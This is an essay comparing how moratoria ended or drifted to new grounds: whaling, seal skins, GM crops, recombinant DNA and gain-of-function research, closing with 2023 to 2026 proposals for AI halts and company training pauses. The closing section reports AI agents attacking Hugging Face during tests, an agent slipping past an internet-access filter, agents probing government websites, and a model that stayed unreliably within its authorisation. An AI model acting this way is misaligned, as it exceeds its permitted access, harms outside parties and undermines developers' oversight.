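Paragraph 10(e) commits the Commission only to consider other catch limits. The assurances that the ban was temporary came from particular delegations in 1982, when the Commission had 39 members. By 2006 it had about 70, and those that had joined since 1982 had given no such assurance.

The opposing argument is that the 1982 vote passed by a narrow margin that depended on governments such as Spain, which said they were voting for an interruption. If other sponsors already knew that they would never agree to lift the ban, they won a binding rule by letting hesitant governments wrongly believe it was meant to be temporary. Morishita's collection of statements in effect supports this charge.

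It is harder to say which governments were misled. Spain and Sweden have the best claim to have been, but neither seems to have felt wronged. Between 1991 and 2006, Spain never sided with Japan on more than 13 per cent of a year's proposals, and Sweden never did on more than 20 per cent. St Lucia, whose delegate had insisted in 1982 that the moratorium was not a total ban, voted with Japan on almost everything from 1996. It may have felt cheated, or may have valued Japan's aid. Dippel could not tell when St Lucia changed sides, because it was already leaning towards Japan when the voting records begin.

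Japan voted against the ban in 1982 and then objected to it, so it was not misled. The United States threatened to shut both Japan and Norway out of its fishing grounds, and D'Amato and Chopra report that Japan gave up its objection "in order to avoid a head-on conflict". Japan was responding to this pressure rather than relying on a promise. But once the ninety days for objecting had passed, it could not renew the objection it had given up. The promised review was then its only way back to commercial whaling inside the treaty, so it had more reason than anyone to expect a real review.

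How governments change their reasons matters as well as whether they do. Babcock wants campaign groups to persuade the citizens of whaling countries to stop seeing their cultures as whale-eating. She would use information campaigns, but also boycotts and direct action, which are closer to force. Dewey argues openly that the moratorium should become a permanent ban for moral reasons. Governments could also act on such reasons without changing the whaling treaty. The European Economic Community restricted commercial imports of whale products from January 1982, months before the moratorium passed.

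Within the Commission, a government that opposes commercial whaling on principle does best to leave paragraph 10(e) alone and say as little as possible about what would satisfy it. A permanent ban on moral grounds would be a new rule and would need three quarters of the votes, which its supporters do not have. Keeping the paragraph takes only just over a quarter of the votes, and governments that want to keep it do not have to give reasons.

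A government that votes to keep the ban for a reason it did not have in 1982 breaks no promise in the text. It is different if the government asks scientists for more tests, or whalers for more inspectors, while knowing that no result would change its vote, because they then spend years on work that cannot affect its decision. Hammond accused some commissioners of something close to this. The American delegation's position on the inspection scheme was also close to it, though the United States had at least stated its opposition openly.

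## 1974 to 2026: other moratoria, kept on new grounds or lifted

The whaling moratorium may have lasted because it has no expiry date, because lifting it takes three quarters of the votes, or because most of the governments that vote have no whalers. Other moratoria combine these features differently, so comparing them gives some evidence of which features matter. Five of them, on seal skins, genetically modified crops and laboratory research, are documented well enough to examine whether the original condition was met, whether the later reasons for the ban were absent when it was adopted, and whether the ban would fall without those reasons.

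Five chosen cases cannot show how common rationale drift is. Moratoria that end on schedule leave fewer documents and fewer aggrieved people than those that don't, so this selection probably includes too many that lasted.

### Seal pups

In March 1983 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, told its members to stop commercial imports of skins from white-coated harp seal pups and "blue-back" hooded seal pups. The Council of the European Communities explained in *Council Directive 83/129/EEC* (1983) that studies had raised doubts about the populations of both species, and that it wanted temporary measures while scientists investigated. It called sealing "a natural and legitimate occupation" where the seals could withstand it, and exempted traditional Inuit hunting.

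The directive was to run from 1 October 1983 to 1 October 1985. To extend it, the ministers needed a qualified majority, about 71 per cent of votes weighted roughly by population, and a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. A large enough minority could therefore have let the seal ban lapse, whereas a minority can keep the whaling moratorium in force.

Cruelty was an issue from the beginning. In 1982 the European Parliament passed a resolution on seal products, and several countries already restricted imports. Canada offered to adopt new rules on killing and conservation if scientists showed they were needed, provided the European Commission based its advice to ministers only on science. The Commission refused because its report had to cover every aspect of the question. That report, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1983)463* (1983), gives three reasons the ban was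 still needed. Two concern the state of the stocks and the market. The third is that Canada and Norway had done nothing about "the objections against the killing of newborn seals".

There were also real scientific doubts. In June 1983 a working group of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization could not rule out that harp seals had declined since 1967, and it knew even less about hooded seals. Under some of the assumptions it tried, the western Atlantic stock could not sustain even Greenland's catch. The group recommended a year of aerial surveys, tagging and tissue sampling. Meanwhile the market had collapsed. The regulated Canadian catch of harp seals fell from between 160,000 and 190,000 a year to around 50,000 in 1983, including very few whitecoats.

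The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/444/EEC* (1985) extended the ban for four years because "doubts still exist" about commercial hunting. Ministers asked the Commission for a new report on the science by October 1987. *Council Directive 89/370/EEC* (1989) then removed the expiry date, leaving only the 1983 start date. The ministers cited a request from the European Parliament, Canada's decision to end the commercial hunt for both kinds of pup, and growing doubts about harp seals in the eastern Atlantic, which were drowning in nets and losing the fish they ate.

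The doubts about eastern harp seals are new evidence of the original harm, not drift. But the burden of proof had moved. In 1983 ministers acted because studies suggested the seals might be in trouble. By 1989, according to the British briefing note *Environment Council* (1989), Britain supported an indefinite ban after a report from its Sea Mammal Research Unit that contained "no evidence to suggest that the ban should be lifted". Virginia Bottomley, a junior environment minister, told Parliament that conservation required the ban, and also mentioned "strong public concern" about the killing (Hansard's *HC Deb 19 May 1989 vol 153 cc321-2W* (1989)).

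The investigation's eventual findings differed between the two species. By Canadian estimates, harp seals in the north-west Atlantic grew from about two million in the early 1970s to more than five million by the end of the century. Hooded seals in the north-east Atlantic fell to a small fraction of their former number and have not recovered. The reason ministers gave in 1983 would have supported reopening trade in north-west Atlantic harp seal skins and keeping the ban on hooded seals, but they extended the ban to every seal species.

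The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1007/2009* (2009) prohibits the sale of products from any seal, of any age, with exceptions for Inuit and other indigenous hunts. The preamble begins by describing seals as "sentient beings" and does not mention declining stocks. The regulation's legal purpose was to replace differing national bans with one rule, because the Union could harmonise its market but had no general power to forbid cruelty abroad. The 1983 directive is still in force.

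One change during drafting resembles the shift in Britain's whaling policy. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2008)469* (2008) had proposed letting traders sell products from seals killed and skinned in approved ways. Legislators dropped that exception. In the preamble, they accepted that humane killing might be possible but said that nobody could reliably check it on the ice, as the European Food Safety Authority had concluded in 2007. A sealer who killed every animal instantly still could not sell the skins in Europe. There was a practical argument for this, as there was for the British position, but in both cases hunters no longer had any way to meet the objection.

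Canada and Norway challenged the regulation at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2014 its Appellate Body upheld the finding that the ban was "necessary to protect public morals", according to the WTO's summary. The Union lost on the ban's exceptions, which in practice favoured its own hunters and Greenland's Inuit. In 2015 it abolished an exception for seals killed to protect fish stocks, and added a welfare condition to the one for indigenous hunters. The ban became stronger, since a defence based on public morals does not depend on how many seals there are.

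The official account has since changed to fit the new reason. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)633* (2023) describes the 1983 directive as a response to "widespread concerns about the annual killing of certain seal pups". Those concerns were part of the reason, but the memorandum leaves out the doubts about seal populations, which were the only reason the ministers gave for making the ban temporary.

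The Commission is now considering those populations again, at the request of people who want to sell seal products. Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia told it that the ban had harmed coastal fishing and made seals less valuable as game. Swedish hunters had an average quota of 1,692 grey seals a year between 2019 and 2022, but could not sell the skins or meat. In May 2024 the Commission began reviewing whether the rules still suit their purpose, including how they affect seal populations. Barbara Slee of the International Fund for Animal Welfare objected in *EU Seal Trade Regulation needs to be celebrated, not evaluated* that the regulation "was never aimed at the management or restoration of seal populations". She is right about the 2009 regulation, but the 1983 ban was officially about seal populations.

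The review had produced no detailed report by November 2025, when the campaign group Humane World for Animals' *REFIT EU Regulation on Trade in Seal Products* (2025) criticised the delay. In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected an amendment that supported keeping the ban, according to the hunters' federation FACE's *European Parliament supports wildlife management principles* (2026). The amendment was to a report on fisheries, so the vote did not change the law.

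The test therefore gives mixed results for the seal case. Scientists resolved the doubts about one species in a way that favoured trade. The moral objection was in the Commission's report from the start, but the ministers left it out of their reasons. Without that objection, most of today's ban would probably fall.

### Swiss crops

In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified (GM) crops, by 55.7 per cent and in every canton. The popular initiative, which called for food from farming free of gene technology, wrote the five-year period into the constitution and set no scientific condition for ending the ban. Scientists could still run field trials, and shops could still sell approved imports, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the government's expert committee on biosafety (EFBS).

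The Swiss government later gave the moratorium a scientific purpose. It funded a national research programme on the benefits and risks of GM plants, which ran from 2007 to 2011, and in July 2009 it asked parliament to extend the moratorium by three years. The extension would win time "to develop scientific principles", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*. In 2012 the researchers reported that they had found no harm to health or the environment from the genetic modification itself, and they thought farmers could grow GM crops beside conventional ones. They also found that the varieties then available would bring Swiss farmers little money.

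Parliament renewed the ban that December. It has now done so five times, and the present ban ends on 31 December 2030.

| Decision | New end date | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Popular vote, 2005 | 27 November 2010 | Food from farming without gene technology |
| First renewal, 2010 | 27 November 2013 | Time for research |
| Second renewal, 2012 | End of 2017 | Small benefits for farmers, and the selling point of GM-free produce |
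| Third renewal, 2017 | End of 2021 | Low public acceptance, and no agreed rules for growing both kinds of crop |
| Fourth renewal, 2022 | End of 2025 | New gene-editing methods, separate supply chains and consumer choice |
| Fifth renewal, 2025 | End of 2030 | Avoiding a legal gap while the government writes a new law |

The third renewal closely parallels the whaling talks. The government had proposed rules that would let farmers grow GM crops in designated areas after 2021. Parliament extended the ban and rejected the rules. Some members who had voted against the rules could then cite their absence as a reason for caution.

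By the fourth renewal, the Swiss Federal Council was arguing that recent developments in gene technology might bring new risks as well as benefits. Editing a plant's own genes had become easy since the research programme reported its results, and officials needed time to work out how to apply the law to it. That is a reasonable response to a change in the technology, but it also means that scientists faced a broader question after answering the first one. According to the article *Gene Technology Act*, Parliament gave the government until mid-2024 to propose a way of approving the new methods based on their risk.

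The government missed that deadline. It announced only in September that it would draft a special law, and planned to bring a bill to parliament in early 2026 (Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years*). Without an extension, the ban would have expired before the law was ready, leaving what Swissinfo called a legal vacuum. The committee that drafted the extension wanted it to run until the end of 2027, but the government persuaded parliament to add three years. The lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42. The upper house agreed with no votes against and two abstentions, Swissinfo reported. The business federation economiesuisse had argued in *Gentech-Moratorium* (2025) that the longer period was unnecessary and would delay useful plant varieties.

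Drift in the reasons for a ban is easier to see in the Swiss record than in the whaling record, because the Swiss government had to put its reasons in writing at each expiry date. It first cited a hope for scientific findings, then marketing, then consumer choice, and then the time officials need to write a law. But marketing was hardly a new reason in 2012. The 2005 initiative was about what kind of food Swiss farms should produce, which safety research could not have settled. The scientific purpose looks more like something the government added than a condition the voters had set.

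It is also hard to call the Swiss case a trick, because every renewal needed an ordinary majority in both houses, and opponents could have forced a referendum on any of them by collecting 50,000 signatures. A government that wins a new vote each time it changes its reasons has a much better claim to keep a ban than one that relies on an old vote.

### The European halt on new crops

The European Union stopped approving new GM crops and foods in about 1998 without passing a law to do so. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the Union had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the moratorium as a political decision to wait until governments had agreed on a stricter system and put it in place.

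Five of the fifteen governments had enough votes to block a crop's approval. Approval took 62 of the 87 weighted votes, so 26 could prevent it, and these five had 30. They could not have kept the halt going alone, however. If the ministers reached no decision, the law let the Commission approve the product itself, but the Commission chose not to.

In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about an alleged European halt on approving biotech products. The American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* dates the alleged halt from October 1998. According to the US trade office's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the European side "categorically denied" that any moratorium existed. In September 2006, the WTO panel found that there had been one from June 1999 to August 2003,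 the month the WTO set up the panel.

The denial affected how the law applied. Since nobody had adopted the moratorium as a rule, the panel treated it as a decision to postpone decisions, and did not have to ask whether science justified it (InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law). The Union had broken a rule that governments must complete approval procedures without "undue delay". The panel reasoned that a government with doubts can refuse an application, or approve it with conditions or for a limited time, but must decide.

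The panel did not consider whether GM products are safe or question the Union's right to assess risks before approving seeds, according to *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*, from CORDIS, the Union's research news service. It also made no recommendation on the general halt, because the Commission had since approved a product. The Oakland Institute, an advocacy group, infers in its *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* that some moratoria on GM products might still be lawful.

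In 2003 the Union adopted the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had asked for, and the rules applied from April 2004. The next month the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for sale as food. The halt ended for imports once its condition was met.

Several European countries kept national bans on growing maize that the Union had approved, under a clause that allowed them to act on new evidence of a risk. The Union's food safety scientists repeatedly found that the evidence did not support these bans. France's highest administrative court struck down the French ban in 2011 and a second ban in 2013. These rulings come as close as any evidence in the five cases to answering the third question of the test, because they show that the French bans fell while ministers could cite only safety.

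Governments responded by changing the law. Directive 2015/412 lets a member state ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons unrelated to safety: environmental policy, town and country planning, land use, social and economic effects, keeping GM material out of other products, farm policy and public policy. Public policy cannot be the only reason given. No reason may conflict with the Union's assessment of the crop's environmental risk, so a minister who thinks a crop is dangerous has to make that case to the European safety authority and base any national ban on other grounds.

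Seventeen of the 28 member states used the new power in 2015 to keep GM crops out of their whole territory, as did Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. Countries that wanted the crops, such as Spain, could go on growing them, whereas the Whaling Commission's single rule for all stocks gives no such choice to whaling countries that accept it. The arrangement seems more honest than the halt of 1999, but it also seems fair to criticise the 2015 directive for rewarding governments for years of weak scientific claims by legalising what they had been doing.

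### The trade rule on provisional measures

The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health contains a rule aimed at bans that outlive their uncertainty. A government must normally base such a measure on an assessment of the risk. Article 5.7 makes an exception where the scientific evidence is insufficient, and attaches four conditions to it:

- the evidence must actually be insufficient for an assessment;
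- the government must base the measure on whatever relevant information exists;
- it must try to obtain the missing information;
- it must review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

The Appellate Body applied these conditions to Japan in 1999. Japan would not import certain fruits until exporters had tested the fumigation of each variety separately. It lost the exception because it had not gathered the missing information in the four years since the agreement took effect, though it could have done so fairly easily. In a second case involving Japan, in 2003, the judges distinguished insufficient evidence from uncertainty. A government can invoke Article 5.7 only if there is too little evidence to assess the risk, not because some doubt remains after a great deal of research.

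The European national bans failed the first condition. According to InforMEA, the 2006 panel found no sign that the evidence was insufficient for a risk assessment of the crops. The Union's scientists had already assessed them, and the banning governments disagreed with those assessments.

The whaling convention has no equivalent, because it requires scientific findings only when the Commission changes a rule. Under a rule like Article 5.7, Japan could have asked a court in 1994 whether the Commission still lacked the evidence to set a catch limit for minkes. Japan would have had a strong case, although the gap in inspection would have remained.

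The trade rule also has a large gap, because it covers only measures that governments justify as protecting health from pests, diseases and contaminated food. If a government defends its ban on grounds of public morals, as the Union did over seals, Article 5.7 does not apply and the government may never have to review the ban. The rule therefore does more to press governments to state their real reasons than to make them lift bans.

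### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. Biologists had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. The signatories worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that live in the human gut. They admitted that these risks were only potential and that they had few experiments to judge them by.

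They asked for a delay until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways of stopping the new organisms from spreading. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. No law enforced the pause, but as far as anyone knows researchers observed it.

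About 150 people, nearly all scientists, attended the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, and one of them, David Baltimore, said at the opening that the meeting would not cover the ethics of altering human genes or biological weapons. After four days the participants agreed that most of the work should resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. The participants continued to rule out a few kinds of experiment, including work with genes from the most dangerous germs. In June 1976 the NIH turned this advice into binding conditions for its grants.

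The participants did little to evaluate the hazards in those seven months. They relied on the second half of the condition, containment, which depended partly on weakened strains that nobody had yet built to the required standard. Critics said at the time that biologists had acted as judges in their own case. A strict reading of the 1974 letter might have kept the pause in place for another year or more. This is the opposite of the failure that whaling countries complain of, because the people judging the condition here had an interest in finding it met.

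There were also wider objections. Erwin Chargaff, whose work had helped reveal the structure of DNA, asked in 1976 whether anyone had the right to make irreversible changes to living things. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer had similar doubts about crossing natural barriers between species. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose mayor, Alfred Vellucci, talked of monsters, halted the riskier kinds of recombinant research at Harvard and MIT. The city then asked a panel of residents with no expertise in the field to study the question. After hearing both sides for months, the panel recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977.

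The Cambridge decision weakens the suspicion that the first pause ended only because scientists controlled the agenda. The people who made it had nothing to gain from the research and could consider any reason they liked, and they reached much the same view as the scientists. They had also heard far more argument than most national legislators hear about whales or seals.

### Gain-of-function research

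Some virologists deliberately make viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, to learn which natural changes to watch for. Critics call this gain-of-function research and fear that an altered virus could escape. In January 2012, after two groups had made a deadly bird flu pass through the air between ferrets, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They ended it a year later, after several governments had set safety rules.

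In the summer of 2014, American federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers who were already funded to pause such experiments voluntarily. Agencies could grant exceptions for urgent public health needs, and the NIH did so for some projects.

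The pause had no expiry date. Under its stated terms, it would last until an advisory board had weighed the risks and benefits and the government had adopted a new policy. The board commissioned a long risk assessment and reported in May 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function work was worrying enough to need extra review, and that some experiments should not go ahead at all. In January 2017 the White House told agencies that the pause could end once they had a system for reviewing such projects before funding them. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted one on 19 December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day.

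The officials considered many more kinds of reasons than the Asilomar organisers had. Under the 2017 system, reviewers had to ask whether a project's benefits justified its risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the work was ethically justifiable. They weighed moral objections project by project, so an objection could stop one experiment without stopping all of them. Opponents of the research thought the system too weak, and reviewers assessed only a few projects in its first years.

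The 2017 decision did not settle the matter. In May 2025, after years of argument over whether the Covid-19 pandemic had begun in a laboratory, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days. The order addressed the same feared harm as the 2014 pause but set a new condition for ending the suspension. A government that still worries about an activity can start a new moratorium, so it gains less than it might seem to by keeping an old one.

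### Power, reasons and dates

| Case | Who could end it | What it took to keep it | Reasons admitted | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal pups, 1983 to 1989 | Ministers of the member states | About 71 per cent of weighted votes | Stocks in the text, cruelty beside it | Yes, until ministers removed it |
| Swiss crops | Parliament, or voters by referendum | A majority at each renewal | Any | Yes, renewed five times |
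| European crops, 1999 to 2004 | The Commission, or a large majority of ministers | 26 of 87 votes and a passive Commission | Missing rules on labels and tracing | No |
| Recombinant DNA | The scientists who called for it | Voluntary restraint | Laboratory safety | No, but a meeting was planned |
| Gain-of-function funding | The White House and its agencies | Nothing | Safety, benefits and ethics | No |

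None of these moratoria ended on an expiry date. The seal ban had two such dates, the Swiss ban has passed five, and the flu researchers set one for themselves, but each stop was still in place after every date. The three stops that did end, on new European crops, recombinant DNA and gain-of-function funding, had no expiry dates. The dates did force somebody to act and to explain. Ministers had to assemble a large majority for the seal ban in 1985 and 1989, and Swiss governments have had to publish a new justification every few years. After the seal ban lost its expiry date, twenty years passed before legislators gave new reasons for restricting the trade.

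An expiry date might still make a difference where support for a ban is weaker. If continuing the whaling moratorium past 1990 had required three quarters of the votes, as adopting it did, just over a quarter of the votes could have ended it. In the seal and Swiss cases, a large majority wanted the ban each time it was due to expire, so the date made no difference.

The number of reasons allowed for a moratorium is also a poor guide to whether it was lifted or kept on new grounds. The scientists at Asilomar allowed one kind of reason and lifted their pause within a year, which fits the view that a narrow agenda keeps a moratorium from drifting to new grounds. But American officials also considered ethics and the value of the research, and still lifted their moratorium after three years, while the European halt of 1999 began with a narrow condition and led to broad national powers. It seems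 to have helped in the American case that people could raise the wider objections elsewhere.

The outcomes fit better with who had the power to lift each moratorium. Scientists and the agencies that fund them ended the two research pauses, and they wanted the research to continue. Ministers and members of parliament kept the bans on seals and crops, and few of their voters hunted seals or wanted to plant GM maize. It is impossible to tell from these cases whether a moratorium ends because one body has clear authority to end it or because that body wants the activity to resume, since the two coincide. The Cambridge residents had authority but little stake in the research, and they let it resume. But they were one city council's panel, and they spent months on the question, much longer than most legislators would.

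## 2023 to 2026: AI halts and the conditions set for ending them

An AI halt is a stop to the training or release of frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A law, a treaty or a company's own decision could impose one. By early December 2026 no government appears to have ordered a halt to training, so AI has no equivalent of paragraph 10(e). There have instead been proposals, bills in the US Congress, and several pauses that companies imposed on themselves. The people behind them faced the question of what must happen before a halt can end, which the whaling governments left vague in 1982.

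### What the law requires

Most of the leading AI companies are American. Tam reports in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the rules, that members of both parties in Congress have proposed ways to suspend or shut down dangerous AI systems, but that none of the proposals has become law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is a set of voluntary safety commitments. Some states have binding rules. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The three states' laws mainly make companies disclose dangers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

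The government has more control over release than over training. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the United States has an informal licensing system without a statute, and a company that the government held back would have no written condition to meet.

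Two other bills, the FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law, though most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The government's AI testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

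Under the SAFE draft, models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. Officials would therefore decide both when to stop a model and when to let it go ahead, much as the White House and its agencies controlled the pause on gain-of-function funding. Unlike a minority of governments at the Whaling Commission, a minority of legislators could not keep a halt in place. The draft has only one Republican sponsor. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear how they will approach AI. Some incoming committee leaders are reportedly lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

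### Five proposals and their conditions

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They warned of serious dangers to society and humanity and described laboratories as in an "out-of-control race", according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The signatories wanted companies and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. If the companies did not pause quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

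The letter also asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and automate away all the jobs. Audited safety protocols would not settle either question, since a system that does exactly what its owner wants can still put people out of work. The first well-known halt proposal therefore raised some of the broader objections to AI, but the work the signatories set for the pause did not address them.

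The companies did not pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that a pause would have achieved little because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared slowing down to study their dangers to researching human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". His company was building such models in 2023, so he had an interest in this conclusion. Still, it is a reasonable objection to a moratorium whose purpose is research, because the research must be possible while the activity is suspended. The whaling scientists could run simulations and survey living whales during their moratorium, but AI researchers can't study a model that nobody has trained.

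FLI organised a second text, the Statement on Superintelligence, in October 2025. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want governments to prohibit its development until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

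The statement's ending condition is the clearest in any of the AI texts, but it is still vague. The statement does not name a body that would declare a consensus or give a measure of public support. The whaling governments, by contrast, had a Scientific Committee, which made a unanimous recommendation on record in 1993. Because the statement also requires public support, the prohibition would not have drifted from its original terms if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still refused it because of jobs or religion. However, many people may hear only of the scientific condition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), published on the day of the launch, mentions scientific consensus in its opening but not public support.

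The signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also called them unnecessary. Russell's position resembles Spain's in 1982, when it voted for an interruption. Moore's is closer to Australia's, and safety research could not resolve his moral objection.

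The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could escape human control, drafted a treaty in November 2025 to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and banned dangerous research. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips. The restrictions are meant to last until AI can be developed without the risks of human extinction, misuse and international instability that the group fears.

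Proposals from inside the industry have been milder. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They believed that companies might soon automate AI research, and that models could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. They wanted society to have "the option to buy time", but competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of AI development.

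The signatories did not ask anyone to stop, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, so they needed no condition for ending a halt. Some had doubts even about the request they signed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new rules would not become excessive.

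Amodei signed too, and in September he published his own plan. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet.

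Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies coordinate their standards and pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Coordination between companies would need an exemption from American competition law, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Amodei wrote that pacing means companies taking adequate time to make their models safe, with evaluators confirming it, and "does not mean halting model training".

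| Text | What it would restrict | Main reason given | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Serious risks to society, and a race out of control | After at least six months, during which experts write audited safety protocols |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Many, from lost jobs and freedoms to human extinction | Once there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
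| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs and dangerous research | Extinction, misuse and international instability | Once development can proceed without these risks |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it seeks tools for slowing down | Automated research could outrun human control | Not stated |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | The speed of progress | Self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face | Not stated overall; for each model, once evaluators confirm that its developer took adequate time |

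The firmest conditions for ending a halt come from campaigners and researchers who cannot impose one themselves. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-resourced laboratories, and rules for what would trigger or lift it and who would oversee it. OpenAI argued the same week that governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)), but neither company's position set out what those rules should be.

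### Pauses that companies imposed on themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026. The companies made all of these decisions themselves.

| Pause | What stopped | Trigger | When it ends or ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Followed the July attack on Hugging Face | After two weeks for the first; 28 August for the largest run |
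| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Followed similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic | After several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent got past limits on its internet access | When OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | A decision to require higher standards, with no incident | January at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

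OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the August pause, which affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run had slipped past a filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. It is not clear when all of the paused work resumed. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, estimated from outside the company that OpenAI's slowdown that autumn lasted about six weeks.

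OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic's delay in November is better documented. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's second essay, in which he writes that the company delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

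Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety, and was moving more than 100 others (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

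Outsiders cannot check whether the condition has been met, which is its obvious weakness. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day pretraining starts. Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway.

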